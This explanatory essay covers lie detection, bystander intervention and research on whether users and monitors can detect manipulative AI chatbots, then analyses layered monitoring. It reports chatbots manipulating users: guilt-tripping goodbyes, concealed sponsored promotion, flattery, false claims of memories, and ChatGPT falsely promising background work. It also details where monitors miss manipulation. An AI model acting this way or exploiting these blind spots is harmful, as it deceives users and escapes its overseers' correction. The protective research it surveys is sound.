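Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The table applies the formula to published averages. The averages for eye contact and vocal pitch come from a 2003 meta-analysis that Levine cites. Those for contradictions and clashes with evidence come from *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which pools 52 studies. The average for checkable details comes from *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021).

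| Sign | Difference (*d*) | Best accuracy from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| Less eye contact | 0.01 | 50% |
| Higher vocal pitch | 0.21 | 54% |
| Contradictions within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| Fewer checkable details | 0.49 | 60% |
| Clash with independent evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

Even a perfectly attentive observer who relied on vocal pitch would detect lies no better than people usually do. Combining several signs can raise accuracy to about 68% within a single experiment, but Levine found that signs that work in one experiment often fail or reverse in the next. Pitch, gestures and hesitation vary far more from person to person than they change when most people lie.

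Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando randomly assigned security agents at international airports to two weeks of training in either spotting suspicious behaviour or questioning passengers about their accounts. They then sent mock passengers through screening. According to Levine, agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds.

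However, some facts only help an observer decide whom to suspect. A neighbour who learns that a nephew is in debt knows why he might want his aunt's money, but not whether he has tried to get it. If observers treated debt as proof, they would catch some dishonest nephews but also accuse many honest ones. If the neighbour learns instead that the aunt's "new roof" doesn't exist, the neighbour has evidence against this particular story.

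False information can also worsen an observer's judgement. The fingerprint experts who changed correct judgements after hearing about a confession had more context, but it misled them.

### Asking for something to check

A question helps only if the observer can compare the answer with something. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes a "probing effect", in which just seeing someone questioned makes observers more likely to believe that person but no more accurate. A cashier who asks "Are you sure about this?" and hears a confident yes may therefore feel reassured without good reason.

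Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting the person being questioned give an account in their own words first, and introducing independent evidence late and gradually. Suppose a social worker knows from telephone records that a nephew rang the solicitor who drew up his aunt's new will. If she starts by telling him this, he can invent an innocent reason for the call. If she first asks how his aunt found the solicitor, an honest nephew will probably mention the call, while a dishonest one has to guess what the social worker knows. If he says his aunt arranged everything herself, the records contradict him.

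She can also ask for details that someone could confirm. Brennen and Magnussen contrast a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Liars tend to offer fewer details like the bus because they know someone might check them. But an honest person may have been alone in the kitchen, so a lack of checkable details is a much weaker sign of lying than a detail that turns out to be false.

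Observers gain little from repeating the same questions and comparing the answers. Across the studies in *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, liars were about as consistent from one statement to the next as honest people, probably because liars can rehearse their stories while honest people's memories change. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, observers who looked for consistency were right 64.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for observers who received no instructions and almost 90% for those who looked for evasive answers. Even the uninstructed observers did unusually well, so these liars may have been easy to catch.

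The fraudster is usually absent from the bank counter, and the customer may believe the fraudster's story. Checking facts still works because it tests the story rather than the customer's honesty. If a cashier at Barclays had learned why the Philipps were moving their money and called the Financial Conduct Authority on its published number, Mrs Philipp's sincerity would not have mattered. But the fraudster had coached the couple to hide the story, which made it difficult to get them to reveal it.

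Evidence also tends to come late. In 2002, Levine and colleagues asked people to describe a lie they had detected. Most had found out from evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. An observer who wants to prevent harm has to look for evidence that might otherwise turn up too late.

### Does it help to know the speaker?

The 69% in the first table is about familiarity with a subject. Students judged interviews more accurately when these covered issues on their own campus, but they did not know the speakers.

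Knowing the speaker could also help. Levine, who is dyslexic, points out that someone who knows him would understand why he transposes things, while a stranger might take it as a sign of lying. In the subtler story about coercive control, Jane's sister would know whether Jane normally cancels plans at the last minute.

But familiarity also brings trust. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks argued in 1986 that as couples grow closer, they become more confident that they can tell when the other is lying, and so more inclined to believe each other. A mother who has known her son's coach for years could be less likely than a new neighbour to question the coach's behaviour. Knowing the target well is therefore probably more useful than knowing the manipulator well, because it helps an observer notice a change in the target without giving them a reason to trust the manipulator.

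### Talking it over

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley had people judge whether statements in videos were true or false, either alone or in groups of three. Groups were right 61.7% of the time in the first experiment and 60.3% in the second, while individuals were right about 53.6% of the time in both. Taking a majority vote among three independent individuals would raise accuracy only to about 55%, which is too little to explain the groups' advantage.

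Klein and Epley suggest that discussion may help a group identify its most accurate member, or bring out observations that one person would have missed. But with high-stakes lies, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, so even after discussion, groups did only slightly better than guessing.

Other results are mixed. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues cite two studies that found no advantage for groups. In their own experiment, people judged whether 16 written holiday stories were true, then saw the verdicts and reasons of one to 13 others before answering again. Accuracy rose from about 65.5% to 68.3%, and seeing more opinions made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen stories that people usually judged correctly, so the advice was right about 70% of the time. With more convincing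 lies, sharing opinions could spread mistakes.

Discussion seems to improve judgement more than extra time to think does. In *Thinking together*, a study of fake news, people judged stories more accurately after a short group discussion than after thinking further on their own.

Discussion could help observers more when they know different things. Klein and Epley's participants had all watched the same video. In the story about blatant coercive control, Angela's neighbour, friend and parents each knew something the others didn't, so a single conversation might have revealed the pattern. But agreement adds little when everyone in the group relies on the same false confession.

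### From noticing to acting

An observer who is right may still do nothing. In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described five steps that a bystander has to take before helping. Applied to a colleague of Jane's, they are:

1. **Notice the event.** The colleague sees that Rob comes to lunch every day and that Jane no longer goes out with friends.
2. **Interpret it as an emergency.** The colleague has to suspect control, not devotion.
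3. **Take responsibility.** The colleague can't assume that Jane's family will deal with it.
4. **Know what to do.** The colleague might talk to Jane alone or call a helpline for advice.
5. **Act.** The colleague has to do it despite the awkwardness and any risk.

Other people can interfere with the second and third steps. If nobody else in the office seems worried, the colleague may decide that nothing is wrong. In a 1968 experiment, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

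Recordings of real incidents are more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that someone was more likely to help when more people were present.

The two findings can both be true, because a crowd can make each bystander less likely to help without making the victim less likely to get help. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single bystander.

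This is only partly reassuring about manipulation. People in a street can see a fight and whether anyone has stepped in, but Jane's colleagues may never recognise an emergency, and each could wrongly assume that someone else has already spoken to her.

### Willingness to help a friend, colleague or stranger

In *Bystander Intervention in Coercive Control*, Walker, Kelty and Ng Tseung-Wong (2024) asked 340 Australians to read about a person who emotionally and financially abused their partner, monitored the partner's technology and isolated them. Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the story that differed only in whether the couple were friends, colleagues or strangers to them. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements about intervening and about possible worries.

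| | Friends | Colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to intervene | 4.06 | 3.79 | 3.42 |
| Worries about intervening | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.80 |

The gap in willingness between friends and strangers is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. Women were more willing than men (3.83 versus 3.57) but also worried more (3.67 versus 3.47). Participants worried most about someone getting hurt and about not succeeding.

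A second Canberra experiment, also titled *Bystander intervention in coercive control* (2024), varied the couple's ethnicity. Its 346 participants were more willing to intervene when the couple shared their own ethnicity. They were also more accepting of less severe abuse when the couple were Indian Australian. An observer's sense of responsibility may therefore depend on who the victim is as well as what is happening.

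Both experiments measured what people said about a written story. The first experiment's willingness score also combined all five of Latané and Darley's steps, so a high score could partly reflect recognising the abuse. Real friends would have to notice the abuse for themselves, then risk an argument or the friendship.

The evidence on whether observers act is less encouraging. Walker, Fenton and colleagues (2024), in *Bystander experiences of domestic violence and abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic*, cite a national survey in the United States in which just over half of respondents had known a victim of partner violence, and only about half of those had ever intervened. The survey couldn't count people who knew a victim without realising it, so people must have acted on a smaller share of all their opportunities to intervene.

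Walker, Fenton and colleagues also surveyed 186 people in Wales who had witnessed or worried about domestic abuse during the pandemic. Those who had received bystander training were more likely to have acted. But people who choose such training may already be more willing to help, and the survey's advertisements recruited people who were concerned about abuse, so we can't tell from the survey how much the training itself contributed.

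Hesitation can also be sensible. In another American study that they cite, a fifth of victims said the abuser had harmed or threatened a bystander. Someone afraid to confront Rob could still talk to Jane or ask a specialist service for advice.

Institutions can make it easier for observers to act on their suspicions. A bank employee who suspects fraud can use the Banking Protocol, which sets out who should act and what they should do, whereas a father who suspects the same fraud has to find someone at the bank willing to listen.

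### Why targets reject warnings

Even a correct and timely warning can fail, because the manipulator has prepared the target for it or because the target has too much to lose by believing it. The way an observer gives the warning may also make the target resist it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom try to restore it, a reaction he called reactance. They may want the forbidden option more, or choose it to show that they can. A daughter who is told "You can't marry him" may defend her right to choose even if she has doubts about the man.

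A relative's disapproval can evidently influence someone despite the risk of reactance. In 2014, Colleen Sinclair and colleagues found that disapproval from family and friends was associated with less love and commitment. They were retesting the "Romeo and Juliet effect", which Richard Driscoll and colleagues reported in 1972 after finding that couples whose parents interfered more became more deeply in love. Worry about reactance is therefore a reason to choose words carefully, not to stay silent.

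Saying nothing may also leave the target without an explanation they need. Hegarty and colleagues reported in 2022 that victims of partner abuse often worry early on about their partner's behaviour but put it down to normal relationship difficulties. Victims said it affected them strongly when friends or relatives took their concerns seriously and called the behaviour abuse. These victims already had doubts, unlike the Philipps before the detective's third visit.

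*Bystander Intervention in Intimate Partner Violence* (Kuskoff and Parsell, 2023) found only 13 suitable studies of what happens when bystanders step in. Victims' reactions also varied with the type of intervention, the type of violence and their relationship to the bystander. The studies provided almost no evidence on whether intervention left victims safer in the long run, so there is little basis for advice about the best approach.

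With that caution, asking the target a question she can investigate seems better than giving her an order. Asking "Could we look up his photograph together?" leaves the decision with her and may produce evidence she can judge without having to trust the observer. The more successful firms in the FCA's review of romance fraud helped customers test the story in this way.

Staying in touch also matters, for the families of scam victims as much as for those of cult members, because a target who rejects one warning may accept a later one. But patience is harder to justify when someone is about to transfer £300,000. If a bank can delay the payment, its staff or a relative have time to check the story with the customer. A friend who can't delay it may have to warn the target bluntly and risk an argument, because waiting until next week for a gentler conversation would be too late to stop the payment.

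## Can people reading an AI conversation tell that the user is being manipulated?

The Barclays cashiers never heard what the fraudster said to the Philipps. When the manipulator is an AI chatbot, an observer may be able to read everything it wrote to the user. That should make manipulation easier to recognise, but a transcript doesn't show the chatbot's instructions or what the user would have done without the chatbot.

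### What a transcript leaves out

A reader with a complete transcript can see how the conversation developed, whereas jurors can't see what led to a confession if police recorded only the confession itself. The reader can also return to an early message after seeing where the conversation led, or stop to look up a claim. The transcript doesn't provide a face or voice by which to judge the AI, but this is a small loss because demeanour is a poor guide to honesty. However, the reader also can't see or hear the user, whose fear or exhaustion a friend in the room might have noticed.

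The chatbot's aim is harder to find. A company can put it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which users normally don't see. A reader with access to the system prompt could compare it with what the chatbot tells the user. But a model can also pick up habits in training that nobody wrote down. For example, it may flatter users without being told to, because people rated flattering answers higher.

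Influence can also build up over many messages. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for a month, and each time it says it is always there for him. Each reply would look kind on its own. Only someone who read the whole month's messages might notice that he had stopped mentioning his friends.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Chatbots can now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, then rated their agreement again. Some chatted with an AI model and others with a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than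 a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI was also better at raising money. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

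Persuasion on this scale isn't necessarily manipulation. The researchers had told the AI to persuade people with information, and its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When they restricted the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

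An observer who expects guilt trips and threats would find little to object to in such a conversation. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take over an hour, while the chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The check might also find no errors. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), another experiment on chatbot persuasion, found that 95.7% of the chatbot's claims scored above the researchers' accuracy threshold. A chatbot can mislead with true claims by leaving out the facts on the other side, and a reader will notice the omission only if they know the subject or look it up.

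### What users notice

Users often don't notice a chatbot's hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling the participants. Of those using an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

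Only 22.3% of the people who used the promoting chatbot said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, this fell to 14.6%, although fewer people (40.7%) chose a sponsored book. People who suspected something were usually right about what the chatbot was promoting. When it had not been told to hide its intentions, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Users' main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

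Users are also poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Someone reading a single shopping conversation would not necessarily spot manipulation better than the customer, because a paid recommendation can look just like a sincere one. But someone with access to hundreds of conversations might notice what no individual customer could, that the AI keeps recommending the same publisher's books whatever customers ask for.

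### Comparing users with later readers

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between users and outside readers. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to use one of five manipulative tactics. One tactic was to praise the user's taste, and another was to claim to remember a physical sensation, such as the smell of bread. When recommending two hotels, the chatbot called one "a boutique gem" and described the other in a single plain sentence.

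Users could click a flag beside any reply they thought was manipulative, but 120 of the 150 users flagged none of the ten replies. The two lead researchers later read a random sample of 150 replies without knowing which had followed the instructions. Each identified 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 2 of the 99 neutral ones. Their hit rate of 88% and false alarm rate of 2% give a sensitivity of about 3.2, well above the 2.1 of the cautious observer described earlier.

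The researchers knew the five tactics thoroughly, could consult written definitions, and read one reply at a time with nothing else to do. Some of the users had also read definitions of the tactics before they started, yet on average they flagged only about 10% of the manipulative replies. Knowing what to look for therefore explains little of the gap between users and researchers. The users were busy planning a trip, and may have lacked the spare attention that seems to help observers infer a salesperson's motive.

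Almost all of the researchers' flags were correct, but a third of the replies in the sample were manipulative. If only one in a hundred had been manipulative, about 31% of the flags would have been correct, assuming the same hit and false alarm rates.

In no known experiment have independent observers watched people's conversations with an AI system live and judged whether it was manipulating them. Such observers would probably do better than users, because they wouldn't be busy planning a trip. They would probably do worse than the two researchers, because they would have to keep up with long replies and wouldn't know where the conversation was going. Both predictions are guesses based on studies of people in other positions.

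### How far do readers agree?

Without ground truth, researchers can measure how much readers agree. Agreement is almost perfect when the tactic is blunt. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 final replies from each app.

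Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation, such as making users feel they were leaving too soon or suggesting that the chatbot would suffer without them. One app, designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates for individual apps ranging from 13.5% to 59%.

Manipulation was about as easy to judge in these replies as it can be, because the readers knew that the user had just said goodbye, so anything that held the user back stood out. The readers had also devised the categories themselves after looking through the replies, so someone else might classify them differently.

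Manipulation is harder to spot in ordinary conversation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiManip, a set of 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants scheme to vote each other out. Five trained students read each dialogue and said whether it contained manipulation and, if so, which kinds. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusations, denials and feigned innocence. Innocent contestants also deny things, so a reader can't tell whether a denial is manipulative without knowing what really happened.

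The table compares agreement in these studies with agreement in a small test by Akbulut and colleagues. The statistics differ, but 1 always means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly what chance would produce.

| What people read | Who judged it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps' replies to a goodbye | Two of the researchers | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Replies from the travel and work chatbot | Two of the researchers | 0.78 |
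| *Survivor* dialogues | Five trained students | 0.43 |
| Difficult replies about public policy | Experts and laypeople | −0.05 |

About half of the *Survivor* dialogues were manipulative, so two students who guessed would agree about 50% of the time. If the agreement score of 0.43 refers to the yes-or-no question, two students agreed about 71% of the time.

The last row of the table understates how often experts and laypeople would agree across all replies. The experts read only a few replies, from a set that Akbulut and colleagues chose for their difficulty. The set left out obviously innocent replies, on which almost everyone would have agreed. But monitors need the most help with difficult replies, and on these the experts and laypeople agreed no more than chance would predict.

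Readers disagree partly because "Was this manipulative?" is a vague question. "Did the chatbot make the user feel guilty for leaving?" is much easier to answer consistently. A company could therefore help its monitors agree by giving them narrow questions, but even monitors who agreed perfectly might miss a tactic that none of the questions covered.

### Finding a tactic does not measure its effect

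A reader who correctly spots a tactic still doesn't know whether it worked. To study this, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected the PUPPET dataset, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot for everyday advice, for example about loneliness, investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. Some chatbots were instructed to use manipulative tactics and had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or meant to benefit the user. Others had no hidden aim.

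Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100. Someone who asked about investing might rate the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investment is risky. The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-4o, score every conversation with the instructions that earlier studies had used to detect manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion.

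Eight of the nine scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, correlated at only 0.14. The detectors may still have correctly identified which conversations contained manipulation, because a chatbot can flatter someone who takes no notice, or change someone's mind with a calm suggestion that no detector would flag.

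Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far higher than the detectors achieved. Giving the models details of each person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers compared the detectors with only the size of each change, but the predictions with both its size and direction. The first rating may also have helped the models, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The predictions were not accurate enough to rely on for an individual user. The best model's typical error was about 20 points. Changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

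PUPPET tested AI models, so applying its results to human readers is an inference, but other experiments are consistent with it. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after a polite farewell from the chatbot, 63 seconds when it pretended to grab them by the arm, and 98 seconds when it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

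A reader would probably be most alarmed by the chatbot "grabbing" the user. Among people who kept writing, 33% of those it "grabbed" reacted negatively, compared with 4% of those who received the teasing remark. The teasing remark looked more innocent but kept people in the conversation longer.

The users' replies can be misleading too. Across the five manipulative farewells, three-quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not, so a reader who saw only that the conversation continued might wrongly think they were enjoying it.

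The trip-planning experiment had a similar result. Users flagged only 4% of the replies that flattered them, but went along with the suggestions in 77% of those replies. They flagged 14% of the replies in which the AI claimed to have human memories and feelings, but accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims.

Counting tactics is still useful for deciding whether a chatbot behaves acceptably, because an attempt to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the instruction to use manipulative cues also led more people to become surer of a view they already leaned towards, in conversations about investments. But a monitor can't tell from a count which user most needs help. To find that user, it would be better to compare what each user believed or planned at the start with what they say at the end, and then ask them about the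 change. Even a large change doesn't prove manipulation, since good advice changes people's minds too.

### AI systems as readers

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies also use AI models to do it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it.

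Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do. The user waited for hours and was openly frustrated. In other cases, the judges identified problems that "appeared to be imperceptible to human users".

This suggests that an outside reader can see things a user misses, but Sheahan doesn't count such cases. The judges also inferred from the conversation whether users noticed a problem, and people may notice one without mentioning it. The report covers bad behaviour in general, from wrong information about an earthquake to code that deleted a user's data, so it doesn't show how well the judges recognise manipulation.

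Selecting conversations in which the user's mood worsens is a particular weakness when looking for manipulation, because a user whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision may stay cheerful throughout.

In OpenAI's own test, more capable models were better at finding real problems and avoiding false alarms. But a more capable model may still lack the facts it needs. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, found that an AI judge without the source material could not tell misleading advice from honest advice.

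A human reader can be in the same position. The hotel that the Paris chatbot called a gem had lower ratings than its rival and cost more per night. Half of the users who received no briefing or warnings chose it. A reader could see from the transcript alone that the chatbot preferred one hotel, but would have to open the two listings to learn that this hotel was the worse choice.

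## What can layers of human monitors add when an AI system is persuasive?

Users of the Paris chatbot missed most of its tactics, while two researchers with written definitions and plenty of time caught nearly nine in ten. A company could therefore ask someone other than the user to watch for them. Layered monitoring assigns several monitors, each a person or program, to watch an interaction and raise an alarm. One monitor may catch what another misses, but extra monitors add little if they all miss the same cases.

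### Six possible layers

Suppose a chatbot has spent a month encouraging Ruth, a retired teacher, to move her savings into a risky fund. Six layers might protect her.

| Layer | Information available | When | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth herself | The whole chat and her own thoughts | Throughout | Question the advice, check it or stop |
| Automated monitor | Every message, and perhaps the chatbot's instructions | Within seconds, or later in bulk | Flag or block a reply |
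| Warning on screen | Whatever the automated monitor detected | Before Ruth answers | Prompt her to think again |
| Company reviewer | Mostly chats that the automated monitor flagged | Often hours or days later | Restrict an account, alert someone or report a fault in the chatbot |
| Relative or trusted contact | Changes in Ruth's life, but seldom the chat | When they talk, or after an alert | Talk to her and help her check the advice |
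| Second approver | The transfer and Ruth's reasons for it | Before the money leaves | Delay or refuse it |

Ruth's brother may remember that she has always hated financial risk, which nobody could learn from the chat. The automated monitor can read every message but may have no information about her savings. A second approver may see only one form, but the form includes the amount of money at stake.

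Some of these layers depend on the automated monitor. A warning appears only if the monitor detects something, and a reviewer who reads only flagged chats never sees the ones it missed. Ruth's brother and an approver who has to check every large transfer can both act without an alarm.

### How much does another monitor help?

Suppose three monitors read every chat, and each misses 40% of the manipulative ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same manipulative chat 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

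Now suppose that 30% of manipulative chats look innocent to everyone, perhaps because the chatbot makes only true statements and nobody knows its aim. Each monitor still misses 40% overall, made up of these chats and one in seven of the rest. The share that all three miss is then:

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ = 30.2%

A fourth monitor of the same kind would lower this only to 30.03%. The monitors' errors are correlated, like those of the jurors, experts and witnesses who all relied on one false confession. Someone with different information, such as the chatbot's instructions or Ruth's bank statements, might catch some of the remaining 30%.

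More monitors also raise more false alarms. If each of the three independently flags 10% of innocent chats, 27.1% of those chats will get at least one flag. A company could reduce false alarms by acting only when two or three monitors flag the same chat.

| Alarms needed before anyone acts | Manipulative chats caught, independent errors | Manipulative chats caught, 30% invisible | Innocent chats flagged |
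|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.6% | 69.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 64.8% | 66.1% | 2.8% |
| Three | 21.6% | 44.1% | 0.1% |

If the monitors share a blind spot, requiring two alarms lowers detection by less than four percentage points and removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms. But the figures in the last column hold only if the monitors make different mistakes about innocent chats. If all three distrust the same harmless compliment, requiring a second alarm won't prevent the false alarm.

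*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a similar arrangement and compared three thresholds for combining verdicts. An AI model judged each conversation five times for signs that a user was forming a one-sided attachment to a chatbot. The model sometimes detected these signs as early as the user's first message. However, the test used only 30 conversations, all written by an AI model, and a single model is likely to repeat its mistakes across five verdicts.

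When monitors work in a chain, a user gets help only if every layer succeeds. If an automated monitor catches 60% of cases, a reviewer recognises 60% of those and a relative acts on 60% of the resulting alerts, only 21.6% of manipulated users get help. Adding another layer can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a case that an earlier layer missed.

### Warnings during the conversation

In their experiment with the travel and work chatbot, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave some users a live monitor called AI Watchdog. A separate AI model checked each exchange, and when it detected one of the five tactics, an animated dog barked beside the chat. Users also saw a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups only learned about the tactics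 beforehand. Each group had 30 people.

| Help that users received | Steered suggestions they followed | Manipulative replies they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only with the dismissable warning did people follow significantly fewer suggestions than with no help. Of those who received it, 13% chose the worse of the two Paris hotels, compared with half of those without help. The compulsory reply did not work best, although the researchers had expected it to. However, the two live warnings did not differ significantly from each other, and with 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

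People who received the dismissable warning flagged few replies, perhaps because they saw no point in flagging what the warning had already flagged. But they did not report more manipulation afterwards than users without help. Unlike the detective who visited the Philipps, a warning can apparently change someone's choice without convincing them that anything manipulative happened.

The monitor made many mistakes. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed an average of about 1.3 of the ten planned manipulative replies (a hit rate of 87%) and warned about 4.1 of the other 18 (a false alarm rate of 23%). These rates assume that the chatbot followed its script, which it did not always do. At the same rates, if only one reply in 100 were manipulative, about 4% of the warnings would be correct. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings,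 but 28 replies may be too few for that to happen.

The figures in the table cover only suggestions that came with a manipulative tactic, so they don't show whether the barking also discouraged people from following good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which mistaken monitors led users away from accurate information.

### Warnings from a system that knew the hidden aim

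Kynnedy Smith and colleagues found a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot, adapted from the one in the PUPPET study, had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

An interface called DISARM interrupted 238 of the participants after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points among the 250 people without DISARM.

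Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and aim to use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan, which a real monitor would not have. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies but agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11), so they abandoned it. The 78% therefore shows how much a warning can help once someone has solved detection.

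AI Watchdog's classifier did far better, probably because it had an easier task. It looked for five tactics that the researchers had written into the chatbot's instructions. DISARM's chatbot could use any of 17 tactics, and the researchers had made it subtler after people in early interviews recognised the manipulation without help.

Even with DISARM's labels, users did not resist in about 40% of their messages. They questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, although one wrote "I need objective advice, not flattery". The disclosures also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when it would be better to leave.

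Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment had no false alarms and can't show how people would react if DISARM flagged an honest chatbot for the same tactics.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A company that sets up a persuasive chatbot knows what it told the chatbot to do, so it could tell users without a detector. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure with 1,500 UK adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued in favour of it. About a third saw no label, and another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

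Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know this, but the experiment suggests that knowing it does little to protect them from persuasion.

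How much a disclosure explains also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that in the e-book experiment, marking books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card gave much more detail, but it disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made people more resistant.

Disclosure could weaken honest persuasion too. If a health service used a chatbot to explain the benefits of a vaccine, some people might trust the chatbot less after reading its instructions. That loss of trust could be worth accepting so that people know who is trying to influence them. A dishonest company could write a false card, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even a truthful card would leave out behaviors that the model picked up in training.

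### Human review at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes automated classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and also human review. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others go to a small team that can ban the account.

This review mainly protects other people from the user. Reviewers looking for threats have little reason to open a chat in which Ruth is cheerful while the chatbot flatters her into losing her savings.

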